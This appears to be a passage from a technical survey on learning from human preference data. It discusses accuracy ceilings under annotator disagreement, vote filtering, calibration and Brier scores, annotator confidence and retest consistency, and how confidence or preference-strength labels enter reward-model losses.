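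The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what information the model has about the annotator. If 62 people are certain of A and 38 are equally certain of B, a model that isn't told who is answering has an expected accuracy of at most 62%. A model that is given each person's tastes could reach 100%. Disagreement between people therefore doesn't limit a personalised model, but each person's own wavering does.

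*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured ceiling alongside its results. Professional designers, five for each set of prompts, compared AI-generated designs on qualities such as typography and colour. The ceiling for a single rater was 74.1%, and a small neural network trained on the data scored 61.1%. A coin flip would score 50%, so the network covered almost half of the distance from chance to the ceiling, although its score looks poor on a scale from 0 to 100%.

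Such ceilings are easy to overestimate when few people judge each pair. If three annotators guess at random, they will split three to nothing or two to one, and on average 75% of their votes will agree with the majority they helped form. Using this figure as the ceiling would overstate it by 25 points, since no model can match more than 50% of random votes on average. With five annotators, the figure would be 69%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, avoids this circularity by estimating the ceiling from half of each item's annotators and scoring models on the other half. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the researchers treat that as a warning of leaked test labels, a ceiling that is too low or a mismatch between the estimating and scoring procedures, not as evidence that the model is superhuman.

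When each pair has only one vote, researchers can't measure the ceiling on accuracy directly. In tests by Chi and colleagues, AI judges and reward models agreed with users on roughly 65% to 71% of website pairs. In a separate experiment on games, increasing the reward model from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised its accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.4%. The models may be close to the ceiling, or they may need more training data or better information about the games.

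### Filtering out the doubtful answers

The website votes in that study come from Arena Webdev Preferences, a dataset of 6,858 comparisons from July 2026. Users described a website or app, two anonymous AI systems built it, and users tried both versions and voted. To keep quality high, Chi and colleagues removed all ties and kept a vote only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the websites. Both websites also had to build successfully, and their code had to differ by more than 5%.

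Removing ties and near-identical websites raises the ceiling because it removes many of the pairs on which users would waver. Removing pairs in which one website works and the other fails to build probably lowers it, because those choices are usually easy. The time limits could do either, since a minimum time, like the one in RSI Arena, removes quick but confident votes along with careless ones.

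Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, filtered people instead of pairs. They tested a scheme that pays people for comparisons in a way that rewards honesty, using 249 of the 5,000 Sushi respondents. These were women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had taken more than 300 seconds to rank the sushi. The researchers say they chose this group to fit their model's assumptions, including that people have similar tastes. In this group, more than 75% of people would have earned a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half for random answers. They report that the scheme also worked with looser selections, in which people were less alike.

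Researchers have good reasons to filter. A vote from someone who never opened the websites tells them nothing about the websites' quality. Doubtful pairs also take more votes to compare models. If annotators make their usual choice 95% of the time, one vote identifies that choice with 95% reliability, but if they make it 60% of the time, researchers need the majority of about 65 votes to be equally sure. A team with a small budget can therefore learn more about which model is better from clear pairs.

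A test set with close cases filtered out can't show how the finished system handles them, and users will still ask about them. Filters based on agreement are especially risky because they remove people with unusual tastes along with people who were guessing. In HelpSteer3, the filter also guaranteed that strong preferences would look perfectly reproducible. Accuracy scores from datasets with different filters are hardly comparable, because any difference may come from the filters alone.

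Filtering the training data can make a reward model unreliable on the kinds of examples that were removed. Chi and colleagues removed failed websites from their reward model's training data, then used the reward model to train another model to build websites. The reward model couldn't score failures reliably, so they had to add fixed penalties by hand, such as −4.5 for a website that didn't build.

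Researchers can remove careless votes and keep the doubtful ones. If several people judged each pair, researchers can report accuracy separately for clear and doubtful pairs to show where a model's score comes from. They can also keep the split votes in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on pairs from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and a fourth dataset into soft labels, so a vote of three to one becomes 0.75. It then compares models trained on these labels with a model trained on the majority's choice.

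### What accuracy misses

Accuracy depends only on which item a model favours, so a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. This makes it a limited test of a method meant to learn from annotators' uncertainty.

The Brier score takes the predicted probability into account. For each comparison, let p be the probability the model gave to A, and let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all comparisons, and lower is better. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score more than hesitant ones. If a model gave 99% to the wrong item, its squared error on that comparison is 0.98, compared with 0.26 if it had given 51%.

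A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often annotators make the predicted choices. For example, annotators should make about 70% of the choices to which the model gives a 70% probability. To check this, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its predicted choices that annotators made. This check works with one vote per pair.

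Comparing three models shows how the measures differ. Each is tested on the same set of pairs, half clear and half doubtful, and for every pair each favours the option annotators usually choose. The first model assigns that option the correct probability for each pair, the second always assigns it a probability near 1, and the third always assigns it the average of the correct probabilities.

| Probability given to the usual choice | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Brier score |
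|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on clear pairs, 60% on doubtful pairs | 77.5% | Yes | 0.144 |
| 99% on every pair | 77.5% | No | 0.221 |
| 77.5% on every pair | 77.5% | Yes | 0.174 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the three models. A calibration check detects the overconfident model but not the one that fails to separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. The Brier score ranks all three correctly but, like accuracy, depends on the mix of pairs. If researchers deleted the doubtful half, the first model's score would improve from 0.144 to 0.048 without any change to the model. The third model would no longer be calibrated, because it would assign 77.5% probability to choices that annotators make 95% of the time.

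*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", were better calibrated and made less confident predictions when the preference was subtle.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced a measure for preference strength, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It is the ordinary correlation, across many random pairs of items, between the absolute true utility gap, |u(A) − u(B)|, and the absolute gap the model predicts. The PDC is 1 if the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones, and 0 if the model has learned nothing about their size.

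A model can put every item in the right order and still have a poor PDC. Suppose three items have true utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and a model gives them 0, 9 and 10. It predicts every preference correctly, but its gap between the first two items is 9 instead of 1, and its gap between the last two is 1 instead of 9. Across the three pairs, the correlation between the true and predicted gaps is about −0.3. Conversely, a model that gives the items 0, −1 and −10 gets every preference backwards, but all its gaps are the right size, so its PDC is 1. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend using the PDC alongside accuracy.

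Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good PDC. An annotator may choose A only 60% of the time because A is barely better, or because A is much better but the two are hard to compare. A model that predicts 60% is calibrated in both cases. But if it assumes the same noise scale everywhere, it will infer a small utility gap in both, which is wrong in the second case. The PDC can detect this error, but computing it exactly requires the true utilities, which in practice are known only in simulations.

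## What confidence ratings and hesitation reveal

Choices alone can't distinguish a small utility gap from a hard comparison, so researchers can also look at how strongly annotators say they prefer an item, how sure they say they are, and whether they show signs of hesitation. These signals are useful only if they predict something else, such as whether the same person would choose that item again or whether other people choose it too.

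### Asking the same person again

The most direct test is to give people the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind in a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. The 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and compared pairs of answers to questions from those histories. In each pair, the chatbot had used the person's stored memories for only one answer. Participants could call one answer much better or slightly better, or say that the two were about the same.

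Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They had preferred one answer in each pair the first time. The researchers counted a repeat as consistent if the person preferred the same answer again, however strongly.

| First answer | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
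| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |

With only 75 judgments, a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 points. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this big would appear roughly one time in five. The real uncertainty is greater, because these calculations treat the judgments as independent even though they come from only ten people. Researchers would need roughly 150 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

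Ties may explain part of the difference. If the second session offered the same five options, an annotator whose view shifted by one step could go from "slightly better" to "about the same", which would count as inconsistent. An annotator who moved one step down from "much better" would still prefer the same answer. The published counts don't separate ties from reversals.

The retested pairs were also atypical, since participants had called one answer much better in 61% of them, compared with 43% of all preferences in the cleaned dataset. An AI model had selected each person's 15 pairs from 100 candidates to favor large differences between the answers, so people in ordinary use would probably face more close calls.

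The researchers nevertheless used this test, which was based on 29 repeated judgments, to decide which data to keep. Their cleaned dataset had 821 judgments: 291 "much better", 382 "slightly better" and 148 ties. They trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" judgments, discarding more than half of the preferences they had collected.

The discarded answers probably contained useful information. If the match rate of 58.6% is taken at face value, a "slightly better" answer agrees with the person's usual choice between 59% and 71% of the time, depending on whether the doubt is spread evenly over the pairs or concentrated in some of them.

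The reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices made by people who weren't in its training data, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. The retest rate is lowered by noise in two answers, however, while the model's score is lowered by noise in only one. A model that always predicted each person's usual choice would score somewhere between 74% and 85%, so there may be more room for improvement than the researchers' comparison suggests.

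### Agreement with other annotators

Collecting judgments from several people is easier than bringing the same people back. In the HelpSteer3 test by Khorasani and colleagues, hidden annotators agreed with the others 3.65 points more often when the others had strong preferences than when they had weak ones. However, the dataset's filter alone would produce such a difference.

Khorasani and colleagues set their strength categories and success criteria in advance. They then shuffled the strengths among pairs from the same subject area 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced as strong a link between strength and agreement as the real data. In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 hidden judgments, the difference in agreement was 4.2 points, close to the 3.65 points in the smaller part. But these checks only rule out chance. The filter affected both parts of the dataset, so the larger sample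 just estimates the same distorted quantity more precisely.

The design would favour easy pairs even without the filter, because it counts a hidden judgment only when all the other annotators agree. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 95% of people making the same choice, and half are doubtful, with 60%. Two annotators will then agree 71% of the time on average. If three people judge each pair and a researcher counts the third judgment only when the first two agree, the test keeps 91% of the clear pairs but 52% of the doubtful ones. The third person will agree with the other two on 80% of the remaining pairs.

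High agreement on strong preferences would also have two possible explanations, a larger utility gap or less noise, and Khorasani and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish between them. The test also doesn't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is the same size as the step from "better" to "much better". MultiPref would be a better dataset for repeating the test because it keeps many of the disagreements.

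### Confidence in people and in AI judges

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked annotators to read a reference story and two others based on the same writing prompt, choose the one with the more similar narrative, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The choice is about similarity rather than taste, but people can still reasonably disagree. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 sets of stories, and the AI model GPT-5 completed the same task.

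The two people agreed on 86% of the sets, and GPT-5 agreed with 81% of the human judgments. GPT-5 agreed much more often when it was most confident. On the 69 sets to which it gave its top confidence rating, it agreed with 92.8% of the human judgments. The published totals imply that it agreed with only about 55% on the other 31 sets, barely more than it would have by guessing.

Human confidence was informative mainly where GPT-5 had given its top confidence rating. In those cases, GPT-5 agreed with 97.0% of the choices people made with confidence 5, 94.6% of those made with confidence 4, and fewer of those made when people were unsure. The researchers report 66.7% agreement at a human confidence of 1, but also that no annotator ever chose 1, so the figure probably belongs to 2 or 3. Where GPT-5's confidence was 4, it agreed moderately often with unsure people but no more often than chance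 with confident ones. This reversal may be an accident, since those 31 sets contain only 62 human judgments, divided among many combinations of ratings.

Much of the doubt seems to have come from the stories themselves. Annotators agreed least, in 73% to 76% of sets, when the two candidates came from different AI models and neither had written the reference. GPT-5 also agreed with people least often on these sets, about 68% of the time. So a confident annotator who agrees with GPT-5 may have an easy set of stories, and this test can't show whether some people know their own preferences better than others.

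An AI judge's confidence can be much less informative when the answer depends on personal taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 was shown participants' stored memories and predicted which answer each would prefer, and it was right about 58% of the time. Its confidence, on a scale from 1 to 100, averaged 76.6 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong. Confidence was more informative for the researchers' own reward model, which had learned from other participants' choices. That model was right 72.8% of the time overall, and 88.8% of the time on the quarter of pairs where its predicted probability was furthest from 50%.

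### Re-reading and going back and forth

Annotators may also reveal doubt without being asked. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of doubt by tracking what annotators read. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of the 300 annotators judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

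Annotators re-read a section in 54% of trials, meaning they left it for another section and later came back. Those who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. But annotators also went back and forth between the two answers in about 18% of cases, and this was more common among those who disagreed.

People re-read the answer they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. These results suggest that re-reading can be a final check as well as a sign of doubt. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, but filtering out every answer that involved re-reading would also remove careful answers on which people agree.

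People who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds on each word, compared with 315 for people who agreed, and moved between sections 2.56 times instead of 2.42. These differences are too small for researchers to infer much about any one answer. With about 3,000 trials, the reported statistics correspond to an association of about 0.06 for both re-reading and moving between sections, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

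The study has no confidence ratings, so the researchers had to infer doubt from disagreement, but people can disagree without being unsure. Re-reading was no more common when the two answers were similar in meaning, which suggests that people didn't re-read mainly because they couldn't tell the answers apart. Partial reading is also hard to interpret, because an annotator who stops early may be careless or may have seen enough to be certain. Annotators skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. The share of words people read was almost the same whether they agreed or disagreed.

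### Answers with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference and that their doubt shows how firm it is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the answers developers use for RLHF don't reflect any preference the annotator already had.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference only when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may then choose differently if they hear about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. An annotator who must pick one of two chatbot answers will pick a winner whether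 they have no real preference or have just formed one.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a problem that repeating the question can't detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste even if they would agree once they shared a definition.

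Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, where the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

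These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, then classified them by hand, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Under that rule, conflicting scores for a greeting will almost always count as a non-attitude. Their estimates of how often people in PRISM score similar material inconsistently also range from 20% in the main analysis to 55% in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold.

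The evidence also consists of scores rather than comparisons, and someone who has no idea what score a greeting deserves may still consistently prefer it to an insult.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. They also found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so inconsistency might bias the results as well as add noise. However, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among different requests on one theme, compared with the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from serious ones could therefore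 look inconsistent.

The best reply to their argument is that standard models of choice already allow for wavering. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and it makes sense to train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often right for preferences people form on the spot. The reply also works for people who have no preference at all, as long as they answer at random. Suppose 30% of annotators have no preference and flip a coin, while 90% of the rest favour A. The share of votes for A is then

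0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

At noise scale 1, the fitted utility gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3, but A still comes out ahead.

The reply fails when people without a preference follow a cue instead of choosing at random. Suppose B is the longer answer, and the 30% of annotators without a preference always pick the longer one. If 60% of the others favour A, then A gets 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the votes and loses. Collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain. A richer model could correct for length, but only if the researchers already knew that these annotators didn't care about it, because someone who likes long answers would cast the same votes.

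To separate these cases, researchers need extra measurements, such as repeated pairs, reworded prompts and answers in swapped order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, a match rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the check would identify only the least consistent annotators.

Even a low match rate doesn't prove that someone has no preference. An annotator who finds two answers equally good but has to choose one will repeat their earlier choice only about half the time. They have a definite view, but they can't record it on a form without a tie option.

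### Why ratings are hard to compare between people

Two annotators who are equally sure may give different ratings, such as a 5 and a 3. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly gave stronger ratings than those from another, and one participant in a study of touch feedback mostly gave top ratings. Researchers can adjust for such habits by comparing each rating with the person's own average, but this method can't distinguish someone who is surer than others from someone who just favors the top of the scale.

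People may also misjudge how firm their preferences are. In the memory study, participants failed to repeat 12 of the 46 choices in which they had called one answer much better. Someone who forms a preference on the spot can be sure of it, then choose differently when another consideration comes to mind. To find out whether an annotator's confidence ratings predict how consistently that person chooses, researchers would need to repeat comparisons at every level of the scale. Measuring a match rate of 70% to within 10 points takes about 80 repeats per level, or 240 per person for a scale with three levels.

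Rating scales can also mix up confidence and preference strength. Thennal D K and Hatzel told annotators to rate how sure they were of their choice, not how similar the stories were, but described the ratings in terms of similarity. A 3 means that one story is "noticeably more similar", and 4 and 5 both mean that one is "clearly and distinctly more similar", so annotators had to decide for themselves how 4 differs from 5. An annotator who is certain of a small difference could follow the instruction and answer 5, or follow the descriptions and answer 3.

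Scales for preference strength have the opposite problem, since an annotator may choose "slightly better" when guessing. The tenant choosing between two flats couldn't express both her strong preference and her doubt on either kind of scale. Researchers could ask her how much better her preferred flat seems and, separately, how likely she is to change her mind, but every comparison would take longer.

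## Putting stated confidence and strength into the learner

Suppose an annotator chooses A over B and adds "not sure". Under the noise reading, the choice is less reliable than usual, so the learner gives it less weight. Under the closeness reading, the doubt means that A and B have nearly the same utility. Every method that uses confidence ratings has to adopt one of these readings or combine them, and the two readings can move an estimate in opposite directions.

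### One doubtful answer, two estimates

Suppose a model fitted to earlier comparisons predicts a gap of 2 in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 1. An annotator then chooses A but isn't sure.

Under the noise reading, the model might give this answer a noise scale of 2, so the probability of choosing A is Φ(gap / 2). The answer is weak evidence for A, and the estimated gap rises slightly, from 2 to about 2.15. For the closeness reading, suppose annotators always pick the better item and say "not sure" whenever the gap is below 0.5. The gap must then lie between 0 and 0.5, and the estimate falls to about 0.3. A less rigid rule would also lower the estimate, but by less.

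The readings also differ for answers given with full confidence. Under the noise reading, such an answer shows which option the annotator prefers but almost nothing about the size of the gap, because an annotator with no noise picks A whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. Under the closeness reading, it is evidence of a large gap.

Which reading is right depends on why people are sure or unsure. The tenant choosing between two flats strongly prefers one but is unsure because she lacks a fact, while she is certain about a brand of sparkling water that she barely prefers. The closeness reading would wrongly treat her preference between the flats as weak and her preference for the water as strong. The noise reading does badly when an annotator hesitates because two answers are almost identical, since it discounts the choice and ignores the evidence that the answers are close in value.

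Researchers could find out which reading fits a group of annotators by checking how both items in a pair do against other items. If people are unsure about A and B because they are close, A and B should do about equally well against C, D and E. If the doubt is only noise, A may beat those items far more often than B. This check needs confidence ratings on many overlapping pairs.

### Confidence as a noise scale

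Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, used the noise reading to learn which vibrations people like in a game controller. Each vibration had four settings: its intensity, the balance between the controller's two motors, the rhythm of the pulses and the length of each pulse. Participants felt two vibrations, chose one and rated their confidence from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). A Gaussian process then estimated the utility of every combination of settings from

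P(recorded choice) = Φ(y · gap / √(2λ² + s²)).

Here y is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. The confidence rating sets the noise scale s, and λ is a small fixed error for sources such as irregular motors. With a gap of 1 and λ = 0.1, the person has a 97% chance of choosing the better vibration when s = 0.5 and a 69% chance when s = 2.

The researchers chose one noise scale for each rating after pilot studies and simulations. The table shows what these values imply with λ = 0.1. For the last column, the model starts with an expected gap of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is then updated on one vote for A.

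| Confidence | Noise scale | Chance of choosing A at a gap of 1 | Estimated gap after one vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 93% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.79 |

A very sure answer moves the estimate about nine times as far as a very unsure one. But no single answer could move it past 0.80, because even a noiseless choice only rules out negative gaps.

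The value for the top rating is risky. If someone clicks the wrong vibration by accident and rates the choice 5, the model gives that answer a probability of about one in a trillion when the true gap is 1. Fitting the mistaken answer then distorts the estimated utilities. The retest in the memory study showed that people do make such mistakes or change their minds, even about choices they felt strongly about.

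Thirteen people took part in the user study. Each made 40 comparisons, which took about 13 minutes on average, and then judged four more pairs to test the model's predictions. The model correctly predicted 48 of these 52 choices (92.3%), but the pairs were mostly easy. The first paired the vibration with the highest predicted utility with the one with the lowest, the second paired the highest with a middling one, and the third paired two very different vibrations with clearly different predicted utilities. The fourth repeated the second pair with the positions swapped. Participants' average confidence on these pairs was 4.38 out of 5.

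As a harder check, participants adjusted the four settings by hand until they had a vibration they liked. On average, the model ranked a person's best design above 81.2% of all possible vibrations. This is well above chance, but the model still ranked nearly a fifth of the possibilities above the person's own favourite. Participants gave the vibration it recommended a satisfaction rating of 6.54 out of 7.

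The study can't show whether the confidence ratings helped, because Zhang and colleagues didn't fit a version of the model without them. Their simulation doesn't show this either, because the simulated user always chose the better vibration. Its confidence was proportional to the utility gap, so a low rating meant that the two vibrations were close in utility, never that the choice was unreliable. The learner recovered this user's ranking well, but the answers it discounted for low confidence were all correct.

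Zhang and colleagues also point out that a single conversion from ratings to noise may not suit everyone, because confidence is subjective and may vary between people.

### Reliability weights

A model with a noise scale predicts almost no errors when the gap between two items is large. Even with a noise scale of 2, an annotator would almost never choose the worse item at a gap of 10. Developers may not want this, because careless people do make such errors.

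*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) handles this with a weight w between 0 and 1 for each comparison. With probability w the recorded answer matches the true preference, and with probability 1 − w it is the opposite:

P(recorded choice) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the true preference points the recorded way. If p is 90% and w is 0.75, the result is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. However large the gap becomes, this probability can't rise above w. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and at a weight of ½ the comparison has no effect, because the result is 50% whatever the model predicts. Below ½, the method treats the label as more likely wrong than right and trains in the opposite direction.

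The method doesn't collect annotators' confidence. It assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of those that fit badly, with a penalty to keep their number small. A sincere answer from someone with unusual taste also fits badly, so the method could discount or even reverse it. A stated confidence of 75% would be a natural starting value for w, since it would help distinguish an annotator with unusual taste who is unsure from one who is sure.

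Researchers can also use confidence only to score the finished model. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research options a particular scientist would choose. Training uses the plain choices, but the test weights each pair by 2 × |c − 0.5|, where c is the scientist's stated confidence between 0 and 1. A pair at 0.5 therefore counts for nothing, one at 0.75 counts half and one at 1 counts fully. Giving firmer preferences more weight makes the test easier, as deleting the doubtful pairs does, so the result isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy.

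### Confidence as a sign of closeness

Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, treat low confidence as a sign that two items are close in utility. Their model uses the same utilities to predict which item a person will choose and how confident they will say they are. The probability of choosing A over B is the usual Φ(gap), where the gap is A's utility minus B's. The confidence rating depends on |gap|, because a person can be equally sure of A or of B.

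Cut points divide the possible absolute gaps into one interval for each rating. With three ratings and cut points at 0.5 and 1, the lowest rating covers gaps from 0 to 0.5, the middle one covers 0.5 to 1, and the top one covers everything above. People don't follow such boundaries exactly, so each rating's probability falls with its distance from the gap:

P(rating i) = e^(−dᵢ) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + e^(−d₃)).

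Here dᵢ is the distance from the absolute gap to the nearest point of interval i, which is 0 when the gap lies inside the interval. At a gap of 0.2, the distances are 0, 0.3 and 0.8, so the lowest rating has a probability of 46% and the highest 21%. At a gap of 2, the distances are 1.5, 1 and 0, and those probabilities become 14% and 63%. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap.

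The model learns the cut points and utilities together from the data, so a person who rarely gives the top rating can have a high final cut point. To guard against overfitting, Wu and colleagues limited the gap between neighbouring cut points to 2 and gave random guessing a 10% weight in each rating's probability, so that one odd rating can't distort the fit.

The model assumes that the choice and the rating are independent once the gap between the items is known, which rules out interpreting the rating as a measure of noise in the choice. For a given gap, a person who picks the worse item by mistake is as likely to report high confidence as someone who picks the better one, although real people may well notice when they are unsure.

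#### Rough surfaces and walking robots

Wu and colleagues tested the method on data from an earlier study of touch. Five people each felt 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which surface in each pair was rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. For each person, the researchers trained one Gaussian process on choices alone and another on choices and ratings. They trained on 20 pairs and tested on the other 30, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

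For four of the five people, the ratings improved both the Brier score and the F1 score, which balances how often a model is right when it predicts a given answer against how many cases of that answer it finds. The results were similar with 10 or 30 training pairs. Because the 100 splits reuse the same 50 answers, they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but they don't add evidence beyond these five people.

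The ratings didn't help with participant 2, who gave the top rating of 9 on 48% of pairs and at least 7 on 84%. A typical training set of 20 pairs would contain only about three ratings below 7, so the model had very little data for placing its cut points. The researchers had also merged the nine ratings into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) for ease of programming. This probably made the problem worse, because the merged scale no longer distinguished participant 2's 9s from the 7s and 8s, which made up 36% of their answers. Wu and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before the ratings enter the model.

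Their other experiment was about ordinary preferences. One of the paper's authors watched pairs of videos of four-legged robots side by side, chose the robot in each pair that walked more naturally and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. This author gave all 472 responses, with 218 ratings of 1, 176 of 2 and 78 of 3. Adding the ratings consistently improved both scores. The author used the whole scale and may have known how the model would interpret it, so ordinary users might give less helpful ratings.

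The robot data also offer some support for the closeness reading. Wu and colleagues tried a more flexible model in which choices and ratings could depend on different mixtures of two hidden functions. It did better than learning from choices alone, especially with more training data, but worse than the model in which both depend on one utility. For this person, at least, confidence seems to have followed the gap closely enough for a single utility to explain both choices and ratings. The experiments show that ratings can help, but they don't show that closeness is the better reading, because the researchers didn't compare their method with one that treats low confidence as noise.

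### Three ways to add strength to a reward model

Language model developers usually ask annotators about preference strength instead of confidence. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators rated their chosen answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option covers both near-ties and doubt, so the data don't show which one an annotator meant.

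The usual loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Three simple changes to this loss can take labels of confidence or strength into account.

- **Margin:** −log σ(gap − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences.
- **Loss scaling:** −m · log σ(gap), so that stronger preferences count more.
- **Soft label:** −p · log σ(gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−gap), with p closer to 1 for stronger preferences.

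Suppose the reward model currently gives a pair a gap of 2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen that gap (positive numbers) or narrow it (negative numbers). For the three labels, m is set to 3, 2 and 1, and p to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75.

| Annotator's label | Usual loss | Margin | Loss scaling | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Better | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
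| Slightly better | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.13 |

Only the soft label narrows a gap between two answers' scores that is too wide for a weak preference. Its target gap, at which σ(gap) equals p, is 2.9 for "much better", 1.7 for "better" and 1.1 for "slightly better". This makes it a form of the closeness reading, in which a weak preference means the two answers are close in quality. The margin follows that reading only for strong preferences, where it requires a wider gap.

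Loss scaling is closer to the noise reading, because it counts a weak preference as less evidence. If three annotators find A slightly better, one finds B much better, and a strong preference has three times the weight of a weak one, the two sides balance and the fitted gap is 0. Without the weights, the gap would be 1.1 in A's favour.

#### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta's researchers trained the helpfulness reward model with small margins (0 to 1) and with large ones (0 to 3). The table gives the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

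| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Average accuracy rose by only half a point. The large margin raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs but slightly lowered it on the closest ones. It also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, and *Llama 2* warns that later reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

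Meta's researchers removed the margin for Llama 3 because they saw diminishing improvements once they had more data, though they give no figures (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A plausible explanation is that a large dataset contains many similar pairs, so the model can learn the size of a preference from how consistently people choose, and strength labels then add little. The researchers also filtered out pairs with similar answers, where strength labels might have been most informative. According to Lambert, training on preference strength has improved some models but hasn't become standard practice.

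*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found another limit, which is that models can overfit the strongest preferences. The paper calculated the strength of each preference from the data and examined the strongest ones separately. On these pairs, the model's training loss fell quickly while its loss on unseen pairs rose. Adding a margin alone helped little because the gaps within these pairs were already wide. Soft labels slowed the overfitting, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well.

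#### Loss scaling and soft labels in practice

Wang and colleagues introduced loss scaling alongside the HelpSteer2 preference data. They compared it with the usual loss and the margin on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Loss scaling scored 92.7%, while the usual loss and the margin both scored 91.5%. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores, loss scaling again scored highest, at 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for the margin and 92.7% for the usual loss.

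HelpSteer2 is a favourable dataset for this test because its filter had made "much better" labels unusually reliable. In unfiltered data, tripling the weight of such labels would also triple the weight of the mistaken ones.

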